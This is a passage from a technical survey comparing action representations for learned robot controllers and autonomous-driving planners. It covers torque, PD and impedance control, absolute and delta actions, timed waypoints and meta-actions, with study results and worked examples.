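*End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning from NMPC for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) uses this equation to convert an expert controller's torques into position targets that a network can imitate. If the arm from the earlier PD example, with $K_p$ = 100 and $K_d$ = 5, is at 0.5 radians and moving at 0.5 radians per second, the network has to output a target of 0.5 + (20 + 5 × 0.5)/100 = 0.725 radians to get 20 newton-metres. The joint may never reach that target, so the Solo12 paper treats position targets as intermediate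 variables that pull on the joint like elastic strings.

However, the network no longer controls the stiffness. Between commands, the torque changes with the joint's position at a rate the designer fixed in advance. If the software also clips targets at the joint limits, the network can't push hard towards a limit when the joint is already near it.

An *end-effector pose* is the position and orientation of the robot's hand or tool, and there are two common ways of reaching it. *Inverse kinematics* solves for joint angles that would put the hand there and passes them to a joint controller. *Impedance control* instead attaches a virtual spring and damper to the hand:

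$$F = K_p\,(x_{\text{desired}} - x) - K_d\,\dot x, \qquad \tau = J^{\top} F$$

where $x$ is the hand's pose, $F$ the force and turning force on it, and $J$ the Jacobian, the matrix that converts joint speeds into hand speeds. Full versions also correct for the arm's inertia. Both methods spare the network the geometry of the arm. Neither lets it say where the elbow should go, which matters on an arm with seven joints, since a hand pose fixes only six numbers. Both can also misbehave near *singularities*, arm postures such as a fully stretched elbow in which the hand cannot move in some direction. Inverse kinematics may demand very fast joint motion there.

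The last option lets the network set the spring's stiffness as well. In *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space*, Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues (2019) had the network output a hand pose and the stiffness along each of six axes, three for position and three for rotation. The network has to learn at least twice as many outputs, but the robot can be soft in one direction and stiff in another.

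Suppose a robot has to press on a table with 20 newtons, and the table is 1 centimetre higher than expected. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, the network sets the target 4 centimetres below the expected surface, so the hand ends up 5 centimetres from the target and presses with 25 newtons. With a stiffness of 5,000, the network sets the target only 4 millimetres below, so the hand ends up 14 millimetres away and presses with 70 newtons. Along the table, however, the higher stiffness keeps the hand on its path, so a controller with one stiffness for all directions has to compromise between pressing with the right force and staying on the path.

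### Early comparisons in reinforcement learning

In *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, Peng and van de Panne (2016) trained networks to make simulated two-dimensional figures copy a given gait. They compared torques, joint velocities, PD position targets and simulated muscle activations, all at 60 commands a second. For a simple two-legged figure that had to run, the choice hardly mattered, with torque scoring 0.90 out of 1 and PD targets 0.91. For a running raptor with 18 joints, torque scored 0.61, velocity 0.87 and PD targets 0.95. Networks using PD targets also learned fastest on five of the seven motions. When the researchers lowered the command rate, torque performance fell fastest, as one would expect when nothing corrects errors between commands.

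The torque-controlled dog moved with an unnatural jitter but coped surprisingly well with bumpy ground. Peng and van de Panne suspect that the jitter, which the scores alone don't reveal, kept the dog's trunk from resting on the ground long enough for their software to register a fall.

Varin and colleagues moved the question to a simulated seven-joint arm with three tasks: hammering a nail, inserting a peg with 2 millimetres of clearance, and pushing a narrow upright block without toppling it. Besides torque, PD and impedance control, they tested *inverse dynamics*, which uses a model of the arm's mass and gravity to compute the torques for a desired joint acceleration. They trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, and counted the steps until the robot reached an 80% success threshold, in millions:

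| Task and algorithm | Hand impedance | Inverse dynamics | Joint PD | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammering, PPO | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Insertion, PPO | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Pushing, PPO | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Hammering, SAC | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.077 | 0.145 |
| Insertion, SAC | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Pushing, SAC | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.90 | Not within 5 |

Impedance control performed best in every row. Varin and colleagues give two reasons. First, the rewards related closely to positions in space, so a network that commanded hand poses found useful behaviour quickly, while one that commanded joints also had to learn the arm's geometry. Second, the virtual spring yielded on contact, which kept the block upright. If the controller doesn't yield, a robot can learn to avoid the block altogether.

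Martín-Martín and colleagues compared action spaces on three tasks with different amounts of contact. A simulated Panda arm, a common seven-joint research robot, had to pass through four points in the air, open a door to 60 degrees, or wipe a table of unknown height. In the air, every action space worked except torques and hand poses with a low fixed stiffness. On the door, hand poses with medium, high or adjustable stiffness came close to 100% success, joint velocities reached up to 75%, and joint positions and torques failed. The robot learned to open the door faster with medium fixed stiffness than with adjustable stiffness, because medium stiffness suited the door's friction from the start.

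In the wiping task, the option with adjustable stiffness wiped the most and pressed with an average of 28 newtons, below the robot's 40-newton payload. The other options either pressed harder or pressed too weakly to wipe. The researchers then ran the wiping network on a real arm without further training, and it cleaned more than three quarters of a drawn line in eight of ten trials.

A later comparison on standard benchmarks doesn't fit this ranking. Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues compared torque, velocity and position commands in *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) and found that none worked best on every task. Torque was the worst choice for Reacher, a two-joint arm that moves its tip to a target. On Walker-walk, a simulated two-legged walker, torque clearly outperformed the alternative they analysed alongside it.

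Plots of the training loss around the trained network showed a rugged surface for torque on Reacher and smoother surfaces for position and velocity, which could explain the difference in results. On Walker-walk, however, the surfaces looked alike. The accuracy of the training gradients didn't explain the results, since the better Reacher networks had less accurate gradients.

The set-up may partly explain the result. Schneider and colleagues ran the position and velocity controllers at the same rate as the network to make the comparison with torque control fair. Robots commonly run these controllers faster than the network, and much of their benefit comes from fast correction between commands. The researchers also tuned the gains for accurate tracking and acknowledge that a more aggressive controller might have led to better learning.

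### The case for torque on legged robots

Most learned controllers for four-legged robots use joint position targets, according to the survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024). *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2022) cites a simulation study in which position control learned faster than torque control at first but could settle on lower-reward behaviour and adapt less well to rapid changes. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also credits torque control with higher rewards in the long run, but notes that the network must run faster to match position control. In its own method, the network sets joint stiffness along with joint position.

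A hopping experiment that has been cited as evidence for torque control favored a network that used feedback. Ganapathi, Florence and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Kinematic Policies*, cite it for the claim that torque controllers outperformed PD controllers on a real hopping robot. The experiment comes from Viereck, Kozolinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Structured Neural Network Policy for a Hopping Task*. The robot was a single leg with two motors on a vertical rail. Viereck and colleagues trained two networks to imitate the same optimized controllers. One output torques. The other output a desired position, feedback gains and an additional torque, which a formula combined. On flat ground, the torque network scored 0.141 and the feedback network 0.182 on a measure based on the squared upward speed of the hip. The torque network also jumped consistently lower.

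A third network, which also output torques, scored higher, at 0.213. But it learned by reinforcement instead of imitation and needed about ten times as many samples, so its score is weak evidence for torque as a command. It also jumped no higher than the feedback network. It let the leg sink closer to the ground on landing, so it needed more upward speed to reach the same height. One reason to prefer torque is that the researchers couldn't train the feedback network by reinforcement at all. They suggest that learning three intertwined outputs from reward alone is harder than learning the torque directly.

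### The 2026 benchmark on a real arm with a camera

Most of these comparisons used simulation, and the networks usually received exact positions instead of images. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026) trained networks in simulation and ran them on a real Panda arm with a camera on its wrist. Each network received a 64-by-64-pixel image, the joint readings and a few other values, and issued a command every 40 milliseconds. One task was to lift a small block, and the other was to push it as far as possible within a marked area.

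In simulation, all four action spaces lifted the block in 98 to 100% of attempts. The real arm separated them. (Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and the times, jerks and distances are medians.)

| Command | Successful lifts | Time per lifting trial | Jerk while lifting | Distance pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 12 of 12 | 3.6 s | 16 m/s³ | 0.41 m |
| Joint position increment | 12 of 12 | 2.1 s | 53 m/s³ | 0.10 m |
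| Hand pose increment | 5 of 12 | 14.8 s | 27 m/s³ | 0.05 m |
| Hand velocity | 0 of 12 | 9.0 s | 25 m/s³ | 0.00 m |

Azimi and colleagues suspect that inverse kinematics causes problems in the move from simulation to a real arm. Any difference between the simulated and real arms' dimensions produces wrong joint targets. The solver can also output abrupt motions that idealized simulated motors carry out but real motors, which have friction and delay, may not.

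Varin and Martín-Martín found hand commands best, but both used impedance control, which computes torques from the hand's error. The 2026 benchmark converted hand targets to joint targets first. That conversion probably contributed more to the benchmark's poor results with hand targets than the use of hand poses did, since Martín-Martín and colleagues got their version to work on a real arm.

Joint velocity commands produced the smoothest motion because small fluctuations in the target affect them less. With position commands, the controller multiplies every fluctuation by $K_p$, which was larger than $K_v$ on every joint. With velocity commands, the position is the sum of many small movements, so brief fluctuations largely average out. Scaling may also account for some of the difference in jerk, because on the real arm the researchers reduced joint velocities to a fifth of their simulated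 size or less, but left joint increments the same or raised them slightly. However, velocity commands were also the smoothest in simulation.

Although the velocity-controlled arm moved smoothly, it had a median of eight collisions per trial while pushing. The arm with joint position increments had none, because the researchers had softened its position controller, which they had to tune carefully to stop vibrations. They also tried torque commands, but these made training harder and were unstable even in simulation.

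### Absolute and delta actions in imitation learning

A robot that learns from demonstrations doesn't explore, so what matters is how hard its actions are to predict. Feng and colleagues tested this with more than 13,000 runs on real robots and over 500 trained models. The models predicted either joint positions or hand poses, expressed either as absolute targets or as deltas from the robot's current state, and the study covered all four combinations.

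The main real-world tasks were touching a cube, picking up a cup, placing a cup on a plate, and moving a cube from one arm to a bowl held by the other. Each task had 250 demonstrations. The researchers divided the workspace into a 6-by-6 grid and spread the objects evenly over it in both training and testing. Partial success earned partial credit, such as 0.5 for touching the cup without lifting it. They also compared two kinds of network. A *regression* network predicts one action and tends to average when the demonstrations disagree. A *flow-matching* network turns random noise into an action and can represent several different good ones. The average scores on the three single-arm tasks, out of 100, were:

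| Network | Hand, absolute | Hand, delta | Joint, absolute | Joint, delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 69.0 | 89.6 | 77.3 | 88.0 |
| Flow matching | 74.0 | 91.4 | 85.0 | 95.9 |

Deltas won by 11 to 21 points. The researchers' explanation is that an absolute target requires the network to work out from images where everything is in the robot's coordinates, while a delta requires only the next displacement. (They ran each kind of action for the length of time that suited it.)

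Deltas score higher on average, and the paper calls their advantage consistent, but its detailed results include exceptions. On the two-armed task, a flow-matching network that predicted joint positions scored 74.7 with absolute targets and 74.6 with deltas. On the same task, with hand poses and 500 demonstrations, absolute targets scored 78 and deltas 72. Deltas can also do worse in reinforcement learning. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) trained multi-fingered hands with both kinds of command, and deltas matched absolute joint targets under one training protocol but fell well behind under another.

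### Why accumulated deltas amplify errors

Feng and colleagues' networks predict a chunk of many actions at once, and a delta inside a chunk can mean two things. A *step-wise* delta is a change from the previous action in the chunk. A *chunk-wise* delta is a change from the robot's state $s$ at the start of the chunk. If the network outputs $z_1, \dots, z_k$, the target at step $i$ is

$$a_i = s + \sum_{j=1}^{i} z_j \ \text{ (step-wise)}, \qquad a_i = s + z_i \ \text{ (chunk-wise)}$$

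Suppose output $j$ is wrong by $\varepsilon_j$. With chunk-wise deltas, the error in target $i$ is $\varepsilon_i$. With step-wise deltas, it is the sum of the output errors so far, $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_i$, so the errors over the whole chunk are $e = L\varepsilon$, where $L$ is a $k \times k$ matrix with ones on and below the diagonal and zeros above it.

The worst possible amplification is the largest factor by which $L$ can lengthen a vector. It is easier to compute from the inverse. Undoing a running sum means taking differences, so $D = L^{-1}$ has ones on the diagonal and $-1$ just below. The largest stretch of $L$ is one over the smallest stretch of $D$. The squared stretches of $D$ are the eigenvalues of $DD^{\top}$, which has 2 along the diagonal, except for a 1 in the first corner, and $-1$ on either side. The eigenvalues of this matrix are known:

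$$\lambda_i = 4\sin^2\!\left(\frac{(2i-1)\,\pi}{2(2k+1)}\right), \qquad i = 1,\dots,k$$

The smallest is $\lambda_1$. Taking its square root and inverting gives

$$\|L\| = \frac{1}{2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{4k+2}\right)} \approx \frac{2k+1}{\pi}$$

because the sine of a small angle is nearly the angle itself. For a chunk of 30 steps, this is 61/π, or about 19. For 60 steps it is about 39. For chunk-wise deltas and absolute targets the factor is 1 at any length.

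The factor of 19 requires errors that mostly point the same way. A constant bias gives a factor of about 18. For example, if every step is 0.5 millimetres too long, the hand is 15 millimetres off after 30 steps. If the errors are independent and random, many cancel, and the typical factor is about 4.

The proposition also assumes that prediction errors are equally large for step-wise and chunk-wise deltas. That may be unfair to step-wise deltas, because a network might predict a single step with a smaller error than the much longer displacement over a whole chunk. The experiments are better evidence, and in them chunk-wise deltas beat step-wise ones by about 10 points or more on average on the single-arm tasks, for both joint positions and hand poses. The proposition can't explain why chunk-wise deltas beat absolute targets, because both have a factor of 1.

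### Joint positions or hand poses

The choice between joints and hand poses depends more on the circumstances. Feng and colleagues repeated their tests with different amounts of data, and the delta scores, averaged over four real tasks, were:

| Demonstrations per task | Regression, hand | Regression, joint | Flow matching, hand | Flow matching, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 70.1 | 77.2 |
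| 250 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 87.5 | 90.8 |
| 500 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 89.1 | 93.5 |

Hand poses worked better than joint positions with the simpler network until there was plenty of data, but with flow matching, joint positions worked better regardless of the amount of data. The researchers think joint positions follow a more complicated pattern, which takes a more capable network or more examples to learn, but have an advantage once learned because they avoid inverse kinematics.

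Hand poses did better, and in some cases beat joints, when the network had to learn from two different kinds of arm or when the researchers started from the pretrained model π0. A hand pose means the same thing on any arm, unlike a list of joint angles. The difference was starker when Martín-Martín and colleagues moved networks from a simulated Panda arm to a simulated Sawyer arm. Networks that commanded joints failed, while those that commanded hand poses still worked, though less well on tasks with contact. *Pixel* (2026), a system for a mobile two-armed robot, uses the same property of hand poses to learn from recordings of people as well as robots. It expresses hand and head motions relative to a frame fixed at the start of each chunk.

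Ganapathi and colleagues found much larger gaps in simulation with two arms. When the arms swept up small particles with spatulas, commanding hand poses succeeded 79% of the time and commanding joint positions 44%. When they lifted and tipped a box between their elbows, the rates were 39% for hand poses and 98% for joint positions. Hand poses don't specify where the elbows go, which may explain the second result. But the script that produced the demonstrations also used hand poses for sweeping and joint positions for the box, so the experiment can't show whether the better action space did better because it suited the task or because it matched the demonstrations. A network that received both descriptions of each action succeeded 86% of the time at sweeping and 98% with the box, so a designer may not have to choose between them.

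### Making the choice and spotting a bad one

It is best to consider contact first. If the hand must press or slide on a surface, impedance control is the natural choice. Fixing the stiffness reduces training when one value suits the whole task, as with the door; otherwise the stiffness should be adjustable. A task that uses the elbows or the whole arm needs joint commands. For legs, position targets with moderate gains are the usual starting point, and torque commands are worth trying only if the network can run fast and training experience is easy to collect.

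For precise work, the designer should check the arm's calibration before choosing to command hand poses. If the hand is 80 centimetres from the shoulder, an error of 2 degrees in a shoulder joint shifts the hand by about 28 millimetres. Ganapathi and colleagues added constant errors of less than 2 degrees to every joint of a simulated arm that had to insert a block into a tight fixture. The network that commanded hand poses never succeeded, even with 1,000 demonstrations, while the one that commanded joints succeeded 85% of the time.

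The amount of data matters mostly in imitation learning. Chunk-wise deltas are a sensible default there, expressed as hand poses for a simple network with about 100 demonstrations, or as joint positions for a flow-matching network or a larger dataset. Planning to reuse the network on another make of arm is a reason to use hand poses. For moving from simulation to a real arm of the same make, joint velocity has the best recent results, at least for lifting and pushing a single block.

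Some bad choices are visible as soon as the robot moves. Jitter usually means that the commands change abruptly or the gains are too high. With a stiffness $K_p$ of 1,000, a 0.01-radian jump in the target changes the torque by 10 newton-metres. Lowering the stiffness helps, and so does interpolating between successive commands, as Martín-Martín and colleagues did in all of their controllers. If the jitter persists, velocity commands are an alternative.

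Drift, a slow departure from the intended path, is typical of velocity commands and accumulated deltas. In the 2026 benchmark, the arm often drifted out of its workspace when given hand-velocity commands. Plotting the position error against the step within each chunk helps find the cause. If the error grows through every chunk and drops at the start of the next, the deltas are probably accumulating, and the designer should switch to chunk-wise deltas.

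Inverse kinematics fails more suddenly. The arm stalls near a singularity, or it lurches because the solver switches to a different posture that puts the hand in the same place. Logging the hand targets alongside the solver's joint targets makes the problem easy to see, because the joint targets jump while the hand targets change smoothly. Good results in simulation don't rule the problem out. In the 2026 benchmark, the hand-velocity network lifted the block almost every time in simulation but never on the real arm.

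## Choosing how much detail a driving planner specifies

The designer of a robot arm mostly chooses among physical quantities, but a driving planner can also issue words. Four kinds of output are common: direct control (steering, throttle and brake values), timed waypoints, a path with a separate target speed, and meta-actions (commands in words). The points on a path are a fixed distance apart and have no times attached.

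Many recent systems use several of these in sequence. A network outputs a meta-action and then waypoints that match it, and a tracking controller turns the waypoints into steering and pedal commands.

Direct control needs the least engineering, but Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that it is hard to constrain and interpret. An engineer can't tell from a throttle value of 0.5 where the car will be in three seconds, because that depends on the car's speed and on commands the planner hasn't issued yet. Software can check waypoints for collisions, road departures and harsh braking before the car follows them. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, add that waypoints force a network to plan ahead and don't depend on the car's geometry.

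Most researchers now prefer trajectories. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) compares 17 planners on the same simulated routes, and only one, DriveAdapter, outputs direct control. Its driving score of 55 is in the middle of a range from 39 to 87, but the planners differ in too many other ways for the scores to show which output is better.

### From waypoints to steering, throttle and brake

Suppose a car is starting the right turn from the earlier example, with a radius of 8 metres and a speed of 4 metres per second. The planner issues five waypoints, measured from the car:

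| Time (s) | Forward (m) | To the right (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 3.84 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 5.45 | 2.15 |
| 2.0 | 6.73 | 3.68 |
| 2.5 | 7.59 | 5.48 |

An early rule for following such a list comes from Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by cheating*, who trained a planner in the driving simulator CARLA. Their controller first computes a target speed from the spacing of the waypoints:

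$$v^* = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\lVert w_k - w_{k-1}\rVert}{\Delta t}$$

where $K$ is the number of waypoints, $\Delta t$ the time between them and $w_0$ the car's present position. Neighbouring points in the example are 1.995 metres apart, so the target speed is 1.995/0.5 = 3.99 metres per second.

To steer, the controller fits a circular arc to all the waypoints, which averages out errors in individual waypoints. It then aims at a spot on the arc beside the second waypoint when the car goes straight, the third in a right turn and the fourth in a left turn. The third waypoint here lies at an angle of arctan(2.15/5.45), or 21.5 degrees, and a PID controller steers towards that angle. A second PID controller sets the throttle from the speed error. The car brakes only if the target speed is below 2 kilometres per hour.

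The official controller of Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short test routes in CARLA, also averages the distances between waypoints, but leaves out the distance from the car to the first one. *Bench2Drive-Plan* gives the controller's settings. The published formula multiplies the average distance by 10, for waypoints a tenth of a second apart. With half-second spacing, the factor would be 2, which again gives a desired speed of 3.99 metres per second.

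To steer, this controller finds the midpoint of each segment between waypoints and picks the segment whose midpoint is closest to 4 metres from the car. In the example, the midpoints are 2.97, 4.90, 6.75 and 8.50 metres away, so it picks the second segment. If it aims at the start of that segment, the error is arctan(0.98/3.84), or 14.3 degrees, which is 0.16 as a fraction of 90 degrees. The controller multiplies the error by 0.75, its integral by 0.75 and its rate of change by 0.3, then adds the three terms. The first term alone gives a steering command of 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. The other two depend on the last 40 errors.

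The speed gains are 5.0, 0.5 and 1.0. If the car is moving at 3.5 metres per second, it is 0.49 below its target speed. The controller clips this error to 0.25, multiplies it by 5 to get 1.25, and then limits the throttle to 0.75. The gain is so high that a shortfall of only 0.15 metres per second produces the full permitted throttle, so the throttle works almost like an on/off switch.

If the car enters the bend at 5 metres per second, it exceeds the desired speed by 25%. The Bench2Drive controller brakes when the excess is more than 10% or the desired speed is below 0.4 metres per second, so it brakes here. Given the same five waypoints, the 2019 controller would only release the throttle and let the car roll into the bend.

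The Bench2Drive controller also cuts the throttle above 5 metres per second, whatever speed the waypoints imply. If the waypoints imply 10 metres per second on a level road, the car reaches only about 5. Test scores therefore reflect both the planner and the controller. Guan and colleagues recommend that researchers report the controller's details, because the controller can hide weaknesses in the planner.

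### Why timed waypoints mix "where" and "how fast"

If the car in the example drove the same curve at half the speed, its five waypoints would cover 5 metres of road instead of 10. At a red light, all five would lie at the car's present position, so a network trained on recordings of a waiting car would learn nothing from the waypoints about where the road goes.

Uncertainty about speed can also distort the path. Suppose the drivers in all the recordings of this turn follow the same path, but half drive through without waiting, while the other half let a pedestrian cross and have covered only 2 metres after 2.5 seconds. A network that averages the two cases places its last waypoint 4.79 metres forward and 2.86 metres to the right. This is almost a metre inside the curve, so the planned path cuts the corner.

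When the planner outputs path and speed separately, the path stays on the curve and only the speed is uncertain. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), the network assigns a probability to each of several target speeds, and the controller uses the weighted average. If the network gives 4 metres per second a 70% probability and stopping 30%, the target is 2.8 metres per second. The car stays in its lane, but rolling slowly towards a pedestrian may be worse than stopping. The separate outputs achieved the same driving score as timed waypoints and allowed a simpler controller.

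Newer planners separate the path from the speed. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes a path of 30 points, one metre apart, with speed predictions every 0.2 seconds for three seconds. The planner in *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) outputs one set of waypoints for the route and a second, timed set whose spacing gives the speed.

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) compared the main options. Its planner receives the exact positions of nearby cars and pedestrians, so camera errors don't affect the comparison. The first version used eight timed waypoints for both steering and speed. The second used 20 path points for steering and chose among target speeds. The third used the path points for steering and the timed waypoints for speed.

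The researchers combined each version with three ways of generating the points. Two used a recurrent network, which produces points in sequence, and the third used a simple linear layer. They trained every combination three times and tested it on 20 CARLA routes that averaged 12.4 kilometres. The normalized driving scores, with standard deviations across training runs, were:

| Point generator | Timed waypoints | Path and speed class | Path and timed waypoints |
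|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, one input vector | 7.4 ± 2.1 | 21.8 ± 2.2 | 20.0 ± 4.0 |
| Recurrent, one vector per point | 11.3 ± 1.9 | 10.2 ± 4.3 | 24.0 ± 10.5 |
| Linear | 8.1 ± 6.5 | 21.3 ± 8.3 | 28.6 ± 2.9 |

The rule-based expert that supplied the training data scored 61.6, so every version was far from solving the routes. Steering by a path and taking the speed from timed waypoints did better than using timed waypoints alone with all three generators. A path with a speed class did slightly worse than timed waypoints with one generator, so the evidence for it is weaker. With the linear layer, the path with a speed class reduced collisions with other vehicles by 38%, and the path with timed waypoints reduced them by 58%. Gerstenecker and colleagues think that a series of future positions helps the planner recognize a critical situation earlier than a single target speed does.

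Timed waypoints have another weakness, even if the planner uses them only for speed. They describe how fast the training car would be moving, which is not always the speed the controller should aim for. The researchers showed their planner a crossing pedestrian under speed limits of 50, 100 and 120 kilometres per hour. The higher the limit, the closer to the pedestrian it planned to stop. The planner had no measurement of its own speed and apparently inferred it from the limit. A slow car on a fast road might therefore stop braking, or even accelerate, to match a familiar braking curve. Waypoints therefore depend on how the training car accelerates and brakes, though not on a car's geometry.

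As with robot arms, it matters whether a driving planner predicts positions or steps that are added together. *Bench2Drive-Plan* retrained a planner called VAD to predict positions relative to the car instead of the displacement from each waypoint to the next, and VAD's driving score rose from 44.3 to 47.5. Summing steps isn't always harmful, though, since the linear layer in PlanT 2.0 also sums its outputs and produced the best result in the table.

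### Reading a meta-action off a trajectory

A planner that issues meta-actions leaves even the waypoints to a lower layer. In *DriveMA*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how much a meta-action should specify. They trained a vision-language model that receives three camera images, the car's recent motion and a navigation instruction. The model first writes a meta-action for the next five seconds, then five waypoints, one per second, so the same network acts as both the planner and the layer below it.

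Nobody has to label the training data by hand, because a fixed rule derives most of each meta-action from the trajectory that a human driver actually drove. The speed part has four labels. In a second version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues give the thresholds, which they obtained by grouping similar trajectories:

- *Stop* applies if the top speed is at most 1.333 metres per second, the car ends up within 1.952 metres of its start and its path is no longer than 1.957 metres.
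- Otherwise the label depends on the slope of the speed over time. A slope of −0.448 or less means *decelerate*, 0.429 or more means *accelerate*, and anything in between means *keep*.

For example, if a car's speed at one-second intervals is 6, 5, 4.5, 4 and 4 metres per second, a straight line fitted to the values has a slope of −0.5, and the label is "decelerate". With speeds of 6, 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4.5, the slope is −0.4 and the label is "keep", although the car still slows down. The researchers acknowledge that labels near such boundaries may be noisy.

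The direction part has ten labels. A trajectory counts as nearly straight if its heading changes by at most 15 degrees and it always stays less than 1.5 metres to either side. If a nearly straight trajectory ends more than 0.75 metres to one side, it is labelled a slight shift to that side. A larger change of heading to the left could be a turn, a lane change or a bend in the road, and the trajectory alone isn't enough to tell which. In those cases, a vision model uses the camera images to choose from a short list of labels.

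Software can also apply the rule to the waypoints that DriveMA plans, to check whether they match the stated meta-action. This check uses broader categories because it has no images. "Turn left" and "change to the left lane" both become "left", so a planned lane change passes when the stated meta-action is a turn. Under the published rules, waypoints that follow the lane round a long bend would apparently fail when the stated meta-action is "follow the lane".

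### Rewarding agreement between decision and trajectory

After training on human driving alone, DriveMA sometimes contradicted itself. At a green light it would write "accelerate" and then plan to stay almost still, because the car had been standing still until then. Zheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to correct this. For each scene, the model produces eight answers, and each answer earns two rewards:

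$$r_1 = R_{\text{meta}}, \qquad r_2 = R_{\text{traj}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{cons}}$$

$R_{\text{meta}}$ measures whether the meta-action matches the human driver's, $R_{\text{traj}}$ measures the trajectory's quality, and $R_{\text{cons}}$ measures the agreement between the two. Training compares each reward with the average for the eight answers. It uses the first reward to adjust only the words of the decision and the second to adjust only the waypoints. If one combined reward adjusted both, training could penalize a correct decision because a poor trajectory followed it. The model could also earn the agreement reward by changing its decision to match a bad trajectory.

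The driving scores below come from the Waymo End-to-End Driving benchmark, which concentrates on rare and difficult situations and bases its score on human experts' ratings of trajectories:

| Training | Driving score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, waypoints only | 7.741 | n/a |
| Imitation, meta-action first | 7.804 | 90.6% |
| The same, after pretraining on driving decisions | 7.893 | 91.3% |
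| Plus reinforcement with trajectory reward | 8.009 | 88.5% |
| Plus agreement reward | 8.052 | 98.8% |
| Plus decision reward | 8.060 | 98.8% |

Rewarding the trajectory alone improved the driving but slightly reduced agreement between the stated decision and the motion. A designer who wants the two to match therefore has to reward the match explicitly. The agreement reward did little for the driving itself. It raised the overall score by 0.04 but lowered the score on the benchmark's hardest scenes from 7.146 to 7.029, which then rose to 7.251 with the decision reward. Agreement also doesn't prove that the words caused the motion, since the network could derive both from the same images.

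A planner also doesn't need language to score well. A larger model from Zheng and colleagues set a new record of 8.079 on this benchmark, but RAP, a planner without language, had already reached 8.043. On NAVSIM, a second benchmark, RAP led by 93.8 to 91.2.

### What happens when meta-actions become finer

A single label for five seconds can't express "slow down for the bend, then speed up". To see whether more detail helps, Zheng and colleagues divided the five seconds into shorter periods and gave each its own speed label. The direction label still covered all five seconds, because the model already predicted it almost perfectly.

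They counted the sequences of speed labels in the training data and calculated their entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of sequence $i$. Entropy measures how uncertain the next sequence is. An entropy of $H$ bits is equivalent to a choice among $2^H$ equally likely possibilities, which gives the last column:

| Period per label | Possible sequences | Observed sequences | Entropy (bits) | Equally likely choices |
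|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 4 | 4 | 1.761 | 3.4 |
| 2.5 s | 16 | 14 | 2.871 | 7.3 |
| 1.25 s | 256 | 122 | 4.453 | 22 |
| 1 s | 1,024 | 221 | 5.100 | 34 |

The entropy measures the uncertainty before the model receives any input about the road. A red light ahead rules out most sequences, so prediction is easier than these figures suggest.

The researchers then measured, in two settings, how far the planned position after five seconds was from the human driver's actual position. In the *oracle* setting, they gave the model the correct meta-actions, derived from the human's trajectory, and it had to produce only the waypoints. In the *predicted* setting, it had to write the meta-actions itself.

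With correct meta-actions, shorter periods steadily reduced the error. When the model had to predict the meta-actions, this benefit disappeared, and a single five-second label worked about as well as anything finer. Increasing the model's size from 4 to 9 billion parameters hardly helped. One likely reason the benefit disappeared is that mistakes add up. If a model got each one-second label right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right only 59% of the time.

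In *Counterfactual VLA*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) divided a 6.4-second plan into timed segments labelled with meta-actions for speed, turning and lane changes. They sampled six trajectories per scene, and the average error of the best one was 0.84 when the model wrote its own meta-actions and 0.48 when it received the correct ones. The model's own meta-actions already overlapped with the correct ones by 92%, so correcting the remaining 8% reduced the error by 43%.

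But the oracle results don't show how well a better planner would do. The correct meta-actions come from the trajectory that the model must predict, so they reveal part of the answer. In particular, timed segments reveal when the human driver will brake, which even a perfect observer could not always predict from what is visible in the scene.

Peng and colleagues also found that fine meta-actions can be worth predicting. Their model with timed segments had a 9% lower error than an earlier version that output only trajectories. The newer model had received additional training, which may account for part of the gain, and the researchers didn't test using just one label for the whole period.

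### Meta-actions compared with written reasoning

A planner could also explain the situation in sentences before choosing a trajectory. Zheng and colleagues compared meta-actions with two kinds of written reasoning. One was free text, and the other followed fixed stages. An automated process drafted and corrected the training texts, and each text ended with a decision that came from the same meta-action labels. All versions received the same amount of training. The errors after five seconds, in metres, were:

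| Setting | Model size (billion parameters) | No language | Free text | Structured text | Meta-action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 2 | 4.02 | 3.93 | 3.88 | 3.62 |
| Predicted | 4 | 3.64 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 3.49 |
| Predicted | 9 | 3.62 | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.49 |
| Oracle | 2 | n/a | 2.51 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Oracle | 4 | n/a | 2.33 | 2.30 | 2.38 |
| Oracle | 9 | n/a | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.38 |

When the model wrote its own commands, meta-actions gave the lowest error at every size. Their advantage over structured text was 26 centimetres for the smallest model but only one centimetre for the largest, which is too little to prefer either. In the oracle setting, both kinds of text did better than meta-actions at the two larger sizes, as expected, since the text contains the same decision plus a description of the scene. The smallest model apparently couldn't use the extra information.

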